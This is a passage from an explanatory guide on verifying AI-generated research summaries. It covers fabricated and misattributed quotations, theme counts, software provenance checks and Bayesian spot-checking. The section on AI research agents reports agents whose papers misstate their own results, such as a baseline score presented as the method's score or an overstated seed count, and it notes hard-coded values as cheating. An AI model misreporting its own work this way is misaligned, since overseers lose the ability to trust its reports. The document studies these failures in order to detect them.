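A single passage can show that a participant mentioned a subject, but to verify how often, the checker has to find every relevant passage and decide where one mention ends and the next begins. Suppose a participant complains that the ethics committee took three months, answers a follow-up question about the delay, and returns to the committee twenty minutes later. Depending on the counting rule, that is one, two or three mentions, so two careful coders could reach different totals from the same transcript. Mannheimer's published codebook lists labels without full definitions, so Lu and colleagues had to consult the dissertation to find out what the codes meant.

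A theme count is easier to confirm as a minimum than as an exact number. If a summary states that nine of 16 interviewees mentioned cost, genuine quotations from nine different people prove that at least nine did. Proving that exactly nine did requires reading the other seven interviews to check that none of those people mentioned it. A reader short of time can ask the model for one quotation and participant code per person counted, check those, and treat the number as a minimum.

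If nine of 16 participants mentioned cost, the other seven may still have thought it was a problem. Interviewers often choose their questions as the conversation develops, so some participants never get the chance to raise a subject. *RAELM* left one set of ratings out of its numerical summaries because the researchers hadn't asked for them consistently. A summary that says seven of the 16 were unconcerned about cost makes a claim that the interviews may not support.

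A theme count also depends on whether each coded passage belongs under its code. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* compared three models with human analysts and found that, on average, 1.2% of the passages the models coded didn't support the code at all. Including passages that only partly fitted their code raised the figure to 12.4%. Any of these passages could add a person to a theme count. Counting can't show whether the theme itself is a good reading of the interviews.

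### A correct count from a fraction of the interviews

A summary can give the right number of interviews even if the model used only a few of them. The clearest evidence comes from Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*. They found five published health-related studies with published data, which included interviews and other documents. In September 2024, they uploaded each dataset to Microsoft Copilot with a single prompt asking for four to eight themes, the number of participants represented in each theme, and supporting quotations, all within 800 words. They ran the prompt three times per dataset and assessed the first output.

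None of the five outputs gave the number of participants per theme, although the prompt asked for it. Copilot took most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages of material, while some datasets ran to more than 150 pages. For a dataset on disputes over food labelling, the results table shows that Copilot gave the same total as the published paper, 47. Yet Copilot drew on only one document for each theme, whereas the original researchers drew on two to eight. (The text of the article contradicts the table, since it states that Copilot did not report these totals.)

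For another of the studies, by Merkel and colleagues, only 15 of the 54 interviews were publicly available. A summary of Copilot's analysis that reported 54 interviews would match the published paper but would be wrong, because Copilot did not have the other 39.

A model may also receive only part of each interview. *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 167 interviews about diabetes care at 12 health centres. Each centre's transcripts totalled about 157,000 tokens on average, and those from six centres exceeded GPT-4o's limit of 128,000. The researchers used software that searched for passages relevant to each question and gave the model only those. The project could fairly be described as "based on 167 interviews", but each statement in the output came from a handful of excerpts.

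As a result, GPT-4o often treated an excerpt as if it represented the whole centre, even when a human researcher had chosen the same quotation and described it more narrowly. It also gave more weight to what centres did well than to their problems, so the researchers added a question about barriers to each topic. Current models accept longer inputs, so tools need to select excerpts less often, but many still do, and the user may not notice.

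Readers can get some idea of how much of the material a summary covers by noting which interview each quotation comes from and where in the transcript it appears. If q quotations came at random from N interviews, the expected number of different interviews would be

N · [1 − (1 − 1/N)^q]

If 12 quotations were picked at random from 20 interviews, they would come from about nine different interviews on average. Some people are more articulate than others, so seven would be fine. But if all 12 came from two interviews, or from the opening pages of each transcript, the reader should ask the model about the rest of the material.

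### How often models invent quotations

Jowsey and colleagues searched the datasets for every quotation in Copilot's outputs and in the five published papers. On average, 58% of Copilot's quotations were fabricated, compared with 15% in the published papers. The figure for the published papers is probably too high, because Jowsey and colleagues had only 15 of the transcripts used in the paper by Merkel and colleagues. They counted any quotation missing from those 15 as potentially fabricated, although it could have come from one of the other 39.

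Copilot's five outputs also varied widely around their average. They contained 58 quotations, 33 of them fabricated. All 14 quotations from the Merkel dataset were accurate. For a study by Dunn and colleagues of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder, seven of the eight quotations were fabricated and the other had altered wording.

Someone checking a summary of this research against the article's text could easily accept a wrong number. The text gives fabrication rates of 44.5% for Copilot and 20.5% for humans, but the article's table lists those figures as standard deviations, which measure how much the five studies differed from one another. The averages in the table are 57.5% for Copilot and 14.8% for humans.

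In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) argues that the experiment overloaded Copilot by giving it a whole dataset and every step of the analysis at once. He repeated the analysis of the Dunn dataset with GPT-4o, giving it one interview at a time and using separate prompts for codes and themes. This produced 273 codes, each with a quotation. He searched the transcripts for a sample of 21 quotations and found all of them, although four had been shortened. He also dismisses the complaint that Copilot didn't give the number of participants, because a researcher can count the files.

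GPT-4o was already available when Jowsey and colleagues ran their test, so the better result is probably due more to the procedure than to progress in models. But 21 quotations is a small sample. If one in ten of the 273 quotations were fabricated, a random sample of 21 would still contain no fabrications about one time in ten. Uploading a folder of interviews and asking for a summary is also closer to what Jowsey and colleagues did than to the procedure that produced the better result.

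Aronson and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and supervised it closely. The lead researcher refined the prompts on one transcript, tried them on a second, and then had Claude code the remaining transcripts one by one and write a report with quotations for each theme. The team compared the report with the full transcripts and found no invented data, but Claude had left out some relevant quotations and cut others so short that useful context was missing. Two interviewers also coded four of the transcripts themselves and found no significant discrepancies.

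This is encouraging, but it is a team's consensus about its own project rather than a measured error rate, and the researchers didn't set out to compare Claude with human coders. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies from 2024 and 2025, most of which used ChatGPT. It describes fabricated quotations as an occasional problem and reports that researchers in those studies consistently considered human checking essential.

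### Searching for a quotation

Before searching for a quotation, the reader should check that it is meant to be exact. The first prompt tested for *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* allowed the models to paraphrase, which made the quotations hard to verify, so the researchers changed it to require verbatim quotations. Ronaghi and colleagues required a quotation for every statement, which reduced hallucinations, and then ran a script to confirm that each quotation appeared in the transcripts.

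The first search should be for the whole quotation, but a genuine quotation may not match, because writers usually tidy quoted speech. *RAELM*, for example, removed filler words and false starts, marked omissions with an ellipsis and put inserted words in square brackets. Any of these changes will make an exact search fail, and so can a line break in a PDF or a different style of apostrophe. The transcript can be wrong too. In one of Mannheimer's interviews, a researcher explains how his team guessed the gender of authors, and the transcript then refers to the "author's agenda". He almost certainly said "gender", so a quotation with the right word wouldn't match the transcript.

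The next step is to search for fragments. Jowsey and colleagues searched for three consecutive words and for key words, and counted a quotation as fabricated only if they found no partial or similar sentence. Unusual words work best because a common phrase such as "I think that" will appear many times. If the quotation contains an ellipsis or brackets, the reader should search for the text on each side separately.

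In an example De Paoli takes from the Dunn dataset, a practitioner explains that the service wants parents to attend group therapy but that "there's never any childcare or school holidays or whatever". The practitioner calls this "a basic" and adds, after a false start, that "we need to be able to provide" it. GPT-4o's version joins "never any childcare" directly to "we need to be able to provide" without marking the missing words. A search for the whole quotation would fail, but a search for "never any childcare" would find the passage. De Paoli considers the shortening acceptable, but under the *RAELM* rules GPT-4o should have marked the omission.

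After finding a fragment, the reader should compare the whole passage with the quotation, because a few missing words can change the meaning. One passage in the food-labelling dataset reports that a 2014 study in New Zealand found traffic-light labels to be the best way of communicating nutritional content. Copilot's quotation leaves out the study and presents the finding as fact. Jowsey and colleagues classed the quotation as modified, a category for quotations that keep the original message in different wording, though a stricter checker might disagree. People alter quotations as well. In one of the published papers, a health worker's list of COVID-19 precautions includes "cleaning used masks", which isn't in the corresponding passage of the dataset.

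If a search finds no fragment of the quotation, the reader should check whether all the transcripts are available before calling it a fabrication. Five of Mannheimer's 30 interviews aren't in the public dataset, so a genuine quotation from one of them wouldn't appear there. If any transcripts are missing, the reader should conclude that the quotation can't be checked without them.

### Checking who said it

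A summary can quote a transcript word for word and still attribute the quotation to the wrong person. Library Carpentry's *Introduction to Qualitative Data* uses one of the Mannheimer transcripts to show how a transcript is laid out. It begins with a list of speakers, and each turn starts with the speaker's name or code, usually with a time stamp. The code BSR01, for instance, refers to a researcher who works with large amounts of social media data. After finding a quotation, the reader should compare the nearest speaker label above it with the person named in the summary.

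In that interview, Mannheimer, the interviewer, says "all of the users were anonymous." BSR01 replies that he couldn't connect the accounts to real identities, but that some people use the same username on several platforms, which is a concern. A summary that attributed Mannheimer's words to BSR01 would misrepresent his view, even though a search for the quotation would find it in the interview.

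Models sometimes mistake interviewers' words for evidence. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, the average error rate rose from 1.2% to 8.6% when the researchers also counted as errors any passages of the interviewer's speech that the models had coded. Aronson and colleagues noticed that some of Claude's excerpts contained both sides of a conversation without showing who was speaking. They also asked Claude to include the interviewer's question where it gave important context, since an answer such as "yes, always" can't be understood without it.

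Descriptions of participants are less useful than participant codes for this check. Aronson and colleagues identify speakers by ethnicity, sex and age, and they attribute two quotations to a "White Hispanic female participant; aged 40 years". Only two of the 16 interviewees were women, so both quotations may well come from the same person, but a reader checking a theme count would need participant codes to know whether to count one person or two.

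## How software matches a number to its source

The simplest automatic test is a presence check, which searches the source for the number. It takes a few lines of code and, in a short source, catches most invented numbers. But it misses misattributed numbers, such as the 412 in "a study of 412 nurses" when the source uses 412 for something else.

A provenance check tests whether a number in the summary comes from the result that its sentence describes. The program has to work out what the sentence is about and what each matching number in the source refers to. Consistency tests such as GRIM and statcheck do neither, because they only compare numbers within one text.

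### Misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of check on papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. The papers come from Into the Unknown, a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open problems in the computational and physical sciences. The agents submitted their working files with their papers, so the researchers could look for every reported number in the experiment records. Because the study compares papers with result files, its error rates don't carry over to ordinary summaries of published papers.

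Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the benchmark's integrity review, which a language model judged. Commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to check whether that description was accurate.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
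| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, measure, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the agent's own files but belonged to something else. Correcting for how the researchers drew the sample lowers that share to 81%. The other six aren't necessarily fabrications, since some came from earlier literature and others may be calculations the agent never saved.

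One paper reported an error of 0.045 that was really a standard deviation from a different run. Another gave 0.9992 as its proposed method's score, which was the baseline's score. A third gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but in the files it was the number of seconds one step took.

The benchmark's judge recorded a similar pattern. Its criterion for agreement between paper and code failed 52% of the time, while its criterion for hard-coded values, a sign of outright cheating, failed 1%.

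A presence check accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. The researchers also made false values by changing the last digits of real ones, and 88% of these matched something in the files. An agent's files can contain many thousands of numbers, so almost any value will appear somewhere in them. A published paper contains far fewer, so accidental matches are less common. However, a number copied from the wrong row of a table would still pass.

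The labels seem fairly reliable. Two members of the research team, working without access to the checker's verdicts, agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after one of them had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so 47 may be an undercount.

### A checker that reads the surrounding words

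Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a provenance checker that uses fixed rules and no language model. It works in six steps:

1. Collect the claims. The program extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. With each number it stores the context, which is the surrounding 160 characters in prose, or the row label, column header and caption in a table.
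2. Collect the evidence. The program goes through the result files and stores each value with the words that label it, such as a column header. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's own prose doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. Match the values. As in the GRIM test, a claim matches any entry that rounds to it at the printed precision. For a percentage, the program also tries 100 times the entry, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804. A program that stopped here would be a presence check.
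4. Score the context. The program counts the words that the claim's context shares with each matching entry's label, and keeps the highest score. It skips entries from bulk data, such as very long tables, because papers rarely take a summary figure from them.
5. Try decoys. The program repeats the matching and scoring with ten false values close to the real one.
6. Give a verdict. The claim is "certified" if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. It is "untraced" if no entry outside the bulk data has the value, and "unattributed" in all other cases.

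If C is the set of content words around the claim and E is the set of words that label the entry, the score is

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|)

The numerator is the number of shared words. Suppose a claim has 12 content words around it. An entry with a five-word label that shares three of them scores 3/√(14 · 12), or about 0.23, which is enough. With only one shared word, it scores 0.07. If the label has 50 words and shares three, the entry scores 0.11. The formula lowers the score for long labels because they have a few words in common with almost anything.

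For example, one paper in the sample stated that a quantity called half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the files matched that value. The better match, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a value of 0.87487, scored 0.38. The decoys ran from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, and none scored as high, so the program certified the claim.

The other paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a component of its model. The value matched 24 entries, so a presence check would accept it. But the highest-scoring match was a configuration setting that the agent had chosen before the experiment ran. It scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program left the claim unattributed. The human labels agreed with the program in both cases.

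The two tests catch different errors. Among the labelled numbers, the context score alone raised the share of accepted claims that were traceable from 77% to 92%, and adding the decoys didn't raise it further. The context score, which uses the words around the number, helped most here because most of the real errors were misattributions. The decoys help against false values that appear near a plausible label. With the context score alone, the program accepted 18.9% of deliberately false values, and with both tests it accepted 1.3%.

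### What "not verified" means

The checker certified 85 of the labelled claims, and 78 of those were traceable. To avoid tuning the rules to the test, the researchers fixed them before labelling any claims, then drew a second sample from new submissions, in which 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable. A certified number is therefore very likely to come from the result the paper describes, although the experiment behind it may still be flawed.

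However, the checker certified only about a third of the traceable claims. In the second sample, people judged 19 of the 31 uncertified claims traceable, so reading "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong for most of them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. In 13 cases it found the correct entry but scored it just below the threshold, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and was mostly about the others. In six, neighbouring values had equally good labels, as happens in large grids of similar results. In the remaining 18, a different entry with the same value scored higher. The first problem would probably be common in summaries, which often pack several results into one sentence.

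Matching on meaning worked less well than matching on exact words. The researchers replaced the word count with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and set the threshold to give the same precision. On the 129 claims set aside for comparing methods, this version certified 21, while the original certified 57. Exact fragments matter in labels such as "rel_l2_std", where only "std" marks the value as a standard deviation.

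### A language model as the checker

A reader can use a language model as the checker by pasting a summary and its source into a chatbot and asking whether the numbers match. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a more careful version. For each claim, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries, and asked for one of the four labels.

The model correctly accepted 95% of the traceable claims, far more than the rule-based checker did. But it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, while the rule-based checker accepted only seven of all 53 unsupported ones. The model was good at confirming correct matches but much worse at rejecting plausible matches that belonged to something else.

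The two methods worked best together. On the 129 comparison claims, both accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were traceable, but almost half of the traceable claims were left unconfirmed. When the model called a claim traceable that the rules couldn't certify, it was right 80% of the time, so the researchers suggest using the model to sort the remaining claims for human review. The rule-based program had already found the three most likely entries for the model, which is help that a chatbot user wouldn't have.

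### Why whole numbers are harder

The checker skips whole numbers because most of them in papers are counts, indices and years. Sample sizes are whole numbers, so these results don't show how well the method would check them. The benchmark's judge did find some errors in whole numbers by reading the files. For example, one paper reported ten seeds (repeated runs from different random starting points) when the agent had run nine.

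Short whole numbers are hard to match by value because they occur so often. Suppose a source contains m numbers with the same number of digits as the one in question, spread evenly over K possible values. The chance that a wrong value appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/K)ᵐ

With 300 such numbers, a wrong two-digit value has a 96% chance of appearing somewhere, compared with 28% for three digits and 3% for four. Numbers in real papers aren't spread evenly, and small ones are especially common, so "12" might be the number of interviewees, weeks or hospitals, or a reference number in the bibliography. Decoys don't help much, since the neighbours of 12 are nearly as common as 12.

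Software therefore has to use a number's context as well as its digits. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that a program must know about a number in a company's financial filings, and the same five work for sample sizes. The table applies them to the nurses' trial.

| What the program must know | For a sample size | In the nurses' trial |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Which study | This trial, not an earlier one that the paper cites |
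| Concept | Screened, enrolled, randomised or analysed | 150 randomised, 139 analysed |
| Period | At which point in the study | 168 at the start of the run-in, 139 after eight weeks |
| Unit | People, schools, samples or something else | Nurses, not hospitals |
| Scope | One arm or the whole trial | 71 analysed in the light-therapy group, 139 in both |

The title, row labels and column headings of a source table usually provide most of the context needed to interpret a number in it. A program that reads only the number's cell misses all of that context.

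NumTrace tests AI agents on 540 questions about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and many of the answers are whole numbers. One question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, but it is the number of shares held by one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

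Zhu and colleagues check a claim's value and what it refers to separately. On questions about group totals, about 91% of the agents' claims passed the value check, but fewer than half also referred to the right thing. In half of these reference errors, an agent gave one member's holding as the group's total. The equivalent error with sample sizes is reporting one arm's n as the whole trial's, which is the reverse of a mistake that Kosuri and colleagues found.

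Across all the questions, 68% to 82% of failing claims, depending on the agent, copied a number correctly but gave it the wrong meaning. The benchmark also counts correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as this kind of error, and without those cases the range is 54% to 72%. The agents saw only the excerpts that a search returned, and missing excerpts caused some of the errors. A model with the full text of a paper might do better.

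Checking meaning automatically also produces false alarms. An early version of the NumTrace scorer passed only 70.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's claims on meaning. After the researchers fixed 18 kinds of fault in the scorer, it passed 93.8% of the same claims. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 claims and still found both false passes and false failures, with an estimated false-failure rate of about 20%. The scorer also had reference answers that Zhu and colleagues had prepared from 216 written rules, whereas an ordinary summary has no such answers to check against.

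### Recording the source while writing

Some systems avoid the search by having the model record where each number comes from as it writes. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), the model links each number to an entry in a structured dataset, and a program compares the two. Whoever sets up the system chooses whether the program requires identical values, allows rounding, accepts equivalents such as "K" for thousands, or allows a margin of error. A number without a link stays unverified, even if it is correct.

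*ScientistOne* (2026) uses a similar method in an AI system that carries out research and writes papers. The model tags each sentence that contains a number with a line in the experiment's log, and a program checks whether the two values agree within 5%. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms in which the program treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result, and at most four were real mismatches.

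That is a pass rate of 98%, but the test is poor at catching misattribution. If the model reported the baseline's result as that of the paper's own method and tagged the line with the baseline's result, the values would still agree. The 5% margin is also too wide for sample sizes. The numbers analysed in the two arms of the nurses' trial, 71 and 68, differ by less than 5%, so the test would accept either in place of the other. A count should match exactly unless the summary describes it as approximate.

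A link to a passage has similar limits. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system that summarises several documents together and links every sentence to its sources. The model copies out a quotation for each claim, and a program then finds the quotation in the document, since models are unreliable at giving positions in a text. Every sentence therefore links to a real passage, but Guan points out that the passage may still not support the sentence, because the model may have misread it or the program may have found the same words in the wrong place.

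In Guan's tests, people nevertheless verified claims 3.4 times as fast with the links. The system also has to avoid merging statements that differ only in a number. "30 killed" and "47 killed" have similar embeddings, so before the system merges two claims, a second model tests whether each implies the other. Without that test, the share of merged pairs that were equivalent fell from 90% to 71%.

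### Two extractors and fixed arithmetic

Software can also reduce misreadings by having two models read the document separately. Skepthical, an AI peer reviewer, does this in the module that checks a paper's numbers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, describe how it works:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each read the paper and list numerical statements to check. For each one they copy the number and a passage of at least eight consecutive words that contains it, and choose one of 11 kinds of check.
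2. A program keeps only the statements on which both lists agree.
3. A third model, GPT-4.1, sees the passage and the kind of check but not the number that the others reported. It states which number the passage contains, and the program drops the statement if the answer differs.
4. Ordinary code does the arithmetic. It might add up a table column and compare the result with the printed total, or compare a figure in the abstract with the same figure in the body.
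5. GPT-5.5 reads the whole paper once more for problems that the fixed checks can't find. The report marks these as not mechanically verified.

The models only find and copy the numbers, and code checks whether they match. If one model invents a number, the error is unlikely to get past the other two. But two models can make the same mistake about what a number refers to, and the third is given too little of the paper to detect it.

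To test Skepthical and 11 other reviewers, the researchers planted errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Several errors concerned sample sizes. In one paper, the researchers changed "290k galaxies" to "29k galaxies" in the body but left the figure of about 290,000 in the abstract. In another, they changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in the abstract. Skepthical found 80.0% of the planted number errors in astrophysics and 91.1% in machine learning.

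A single model did about as well when given detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 found 79.5% and 91.1% of the errors with a detailed prompt based on Skepthical's own instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 found 55.8% of the number errors in astrophysics when the prompt only asked for a referee report, and 79.1% with the detailed prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the detailed prompt raised the figure from 13.3% to 57.8%. These models are all older now, but the differences suggest that someone who wants a model to check numbers should ask for that explicitly and list what to compare.

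The benchmark tests papers for internal consistency, which includes comparing the abstract with the body, a task close to checking a summary against its source. A more serious limitation is that each planted error was a value changed to contradict another part of the paper. None was a correct number moved to the wrong group, which is the error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found most often.

### Scoring the numbers in a whole summary

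Researchers who compare many summaries often want a score for each one instead of a list of verdicts. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, propose the Composite Hallucination Index, which scores three things separately from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more faithful summaries. E covers entities such as people and companies, R covers the relations between them, and Q covers quantities. The index is their harmonic mean:

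CHI = 3 / (1/E + 1/R + 1/Q)

The index is the harmonic mean of the entity, relation and quantity scores, so one low score pulls it down. In one example, a summary reported that a company's revenue had grown by 18%, but the source gave 12%. The summary scored 0.92 for entities and 0.89 for relations, which alone would give an index of about 0.90. The quantity score of 0.36 lowered it to about 0.6.

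The quantity score counts a number as a match if it is in the source, is within 5% of a number in the source, or can be calculated from the source's numbers. The program looks at the context only to choose between several matches, so the wrong figure would have matched if the source had mentioned 18% growth for a different company. The misattributed numbers in the agents' papers are evidence against Katwe and colleagues' reasoning that a number is either present in the source or not, and can't be partly correct.

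Human ratings don't support the quantity score either. Katwe and colleagues used news summaries from 16 older systems, which people had rated for consistency with the source and other qualities. Across the systems, the correlation between average quantity score and average consistency rating was only 0.07. The whole index had a correlation of 0.25 with consistency and 0.66 with an average of all the ratings, but that average includes qualities unrelated to faithfulness, such as fluency.

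*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries by comparing them with the source. The sources are passages from novels, roughly 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Some errors occurred naturally in summaries written by language models, and the researchers had models insert others into summaries written by people. A model got credit for an error only if its explanation identified the same problem as the answer key.

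Wrong numbers were among the easiest errors to find. GPT-5.2 detected 82.8% of them, but only 36.3% of errors in the order of events. When a summary puts two events in the wrong order, both events are in the source and only the connection between them is wrong. In this respect, a misattributed number is more like an ordering error than like an altered number. The researchers haven't tested whether the results hold for other kinds of text, and scientific papers state their numbers more explicitly than novels do.

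## What a match or mismatch says about the rest of the summary

If a number in a summary matches the source, the reader knows that number is right. The match is also good evidence for the rest of the summary if bad summaries nearly always get that number wrong, but it is very little evidence if they usually get it right.

### Bayes' rule for a single detail

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Let F mean that the model made the summary up and M mean that a chosen detail matches the source. Then

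P(F | M) = P(M | F) · P(F) / [P(M | F) · P(F) + P(M | not F) · P(not F)]

Here P(F) is the probability that the summary is fabricated, before the check. P(M | F) is the probability that a fabricated summary matches the source detail, and P(F | M) is the probability that the summary is fabricated after the reader finds a match.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 20% of a tool's summaries are fabricated and the rest are faithful. The sample size matches in 95% of the faithful summaries and, by luck, in 5% of the fabricated ones. Out of 1,000 summaries:

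| | Match | Mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Faithful | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

Of the 770 summaries that match, 10 are fabricated, so a match lowers the probability of fabrication from 20% to about 1%. Of the 230 that don't match, 190 are fabricated, so a mismatch raises the probability to about 83%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of fabrication start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. A match multiplies them by P(M | F) / P(M | not F), which is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. A mismatch multiplies them by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Each multiplier is called a likelihood ratio, and it measures how informative the check is. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

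The 83% figure assumes careful checking, with only 5% of faithful summaries appearing not to match the paper. A reader who confuses the number enrolled with the number analysed will see many more false mismatches. If 30% of faithful summaries seemed not to match, a mismatch would raise the probability of fabrication to only 44%. It is therefore worth ruling out a different n, a rounded figure or another version of the paper before distrusting the summary.

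The example also divides summaries into completely faithful and completely made up, which leaves out the most common kind of bad summary. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a language model evaluated 103 summaries. Most of the errors were subtle inaccuracies or unsupported inferences, not wholesale hallucinations. A more realistic example, again with invented figures, needs a third group for summaries that are based on the source but contain an error somewhere other than the sample size.

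| Kind of summary | Share before the check | Chance of a match | Share after a match | Share after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 44% |
| Based on the source, with an error elsewhere | 25% | 90% | 25% | 23% |
| Faithful throughout | 70% | 95% | 75% | 33% |

A match nearly rules out fabrication, but it raises the probability that the whole summary is faithful only from 70% to 75%, leaving a 25% chance of an error elsewhere. Models that have the source usually copy the sample size correctly even when they get other things wrong, so a correct sample size can't distinguish a faithful summary from one with other errors.

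### Choosing an informative detail

Most papers give the sample size in the abstract, so a model that had only the abstract will report it as reliably as one that had the full paper. A match is evidence that the model had at least the abstract, but it doesn't help distinguish between these two cases, for which the likelihood ratio is 1. To test whether the model read the rest, the reader needs a detail that appears only in the body of the paper.

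A match on a round or easily guessed number is weak evidence. Many trials last 12 weeks and many surveys have about 1,000 respondents, so a model can get these right without any source. If a fabricated summary had a 40% chance of guessing the detail instead of 5%, the probability of fabrication after a match in the first example would be almost 10%, not 1%.

A widely repeated number in a summary may also come from the model's training data. If hundreds of news articles reported a study's main result, a correct figure in the summary doesn't show that the model used the paper. It doesn't even show that the figure came from the study, because the articles may have copied it from one another.

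Matching several details from one sentence provides little more evidence than matching one. If two details were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/19, two matches would lower the probability of fabrication from 20% to 0.07%. But the nurses' trial gives the numbers analysed in its two arms, 71 and 68, in the same sentence. A model that copied one of them also had the other in its input, so the second match adds almost no evidence. The total of 139 adds none, since it is the sum of the two.

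The next table applies these points to the nurses' trial, assuming that the abstract gives the number randomised, the length of the trial and the misprinted 193 as the number analysed.

| Detail in the summary | How a model could get it without the full paper | What a match is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 150 nurses randomised | From the abstract | The model had at least the abstract |
| Eight weeks | From the abstract, or by guessing | Very little |
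| 139 nurses analysed | Only by an unlikely guess | The model had the results section |
| 71 analysed in the light-therapy group | Only by an unlikely guess | The same, with little added if 139 already matched |
| A two-week run-in with a sleep diary | Only by an unlikely guess | The model had the methods section |

The number analysed is especially useful to check because the misprint means the abstract and the body give different figures. A summary that gives 139 almost certainly drew on the body. If it gives 193, the model may have had only the abstract, or it may have had the full paper and copied the abstract's wrong figure.

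Specific numbers from the results, such as how many people dropped out of one arm or had a particular side effect, are therefore good details to check. If a short summary contains none, the reader can ask the model for one, but a correct answer shows only that the model can find the number now. A model that can search the web may have looked the paper up after writing the summary.

Obscure details also have a drawback, since faithful summaries get them wrong more often. Suppose the match rate for faithful summaries falls from 95% to 80%, while fabricated ones still match 5% of the time. A match lowers the probability of fabrication from 20% to 1.5%, almost as far as before, but a mismatch raises it to only 54% instead of 83%. A match on an obscure detail is therefore good evidence that the model had the paper, but a mismatch is poor evidence that it didn't.

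### How many claims to check

Even a well-chosen detail is only one claim among many. Suppose a long summary contains N claims, of which w are wrong, and the reader checks k of them at random. The chance that the reader misses every error is

C(N − w, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 4 wrong claims among 40 and five checks, this is

36/40 · 35/39 · 34/38 · 33/37 · 32/36 ≈ 0.57

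If 4 of a summary's 40 claims are wrong, five random checks find no errors 57% of the time. Ten checks find none 30% of the time, and 20 checks find none 5% of the time. If only one claim is wrong, five checks miss it 87.5% of the time, no matter how serious the error is.

A reader who has found no errors can turn the calculation round and work out how high the error rate could still be. If a share p of all claims is wrong, n random checks find no error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

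p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 30 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10%, because any higher rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. After 300 clean checks, the limit is about 1%. The shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of checks, overestimates the limit for small samples. After five clean checks it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%, which is still high. De Paoli searched for 21 of GPT-4o's quotations and found them all, which puts the limit at about 13% if he chose them at random.

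This formula is for a large pool of claims, such as everything a tool writes in a month. For a single summary the limit is lower, because each claim found correct leaves fewer that could be wrong. If a reader checks 30 of 40 claims and finds no error, at most ten can be wrong. If two claims were wrong, the check would miss both about 6% of the time, and if three were wrong, it would miss all three about 1% of the time. The 95% limit is therefore two wrong claims out of 40, or 5%.

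A reader who wants to judge a tool should check claims from many summaries. If the model lost half of a document, most of the errors in the summary of that document would have the same cause. Thirty claims from two summaries are therefore weaker evidence about the tool than one claim from each of 30 summaries.

These figures hold only if the claims to check are chosen at random. Readers tend to check whatever is quickest, which usually means numbers. Suppose 12 of the 40 claims are numbers and all four errors are in the other 28. A reader who checks every number will find no errors, however carefully they work. Checking 12 claims chosen at random from all 40 would find at least one error 78% of the time.

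The reader can choose claims at random by numbering them and using a random-number generator. A reader who particularly cares about the numerical claims can check all of them, then draw a separate random sample from the other claims. The limit from each sample applies only to the kind of claim sampled.

### Whether easy details predict the rest

There is only weak evidence that models that get the easy details right also get the rest right. At least five of the eight errors that Liu and colleagues found in abstracts of their own paper involved no wrong number, so a reader who compared only the figures would have missed them. Gemini's abstract, for example, named a fact-checking tool called FactCheck, but the paper used FaStFact. Kimi's abstract said GPT and Claude had the most similar writing, but the paper described the similarity as general and named no pair.

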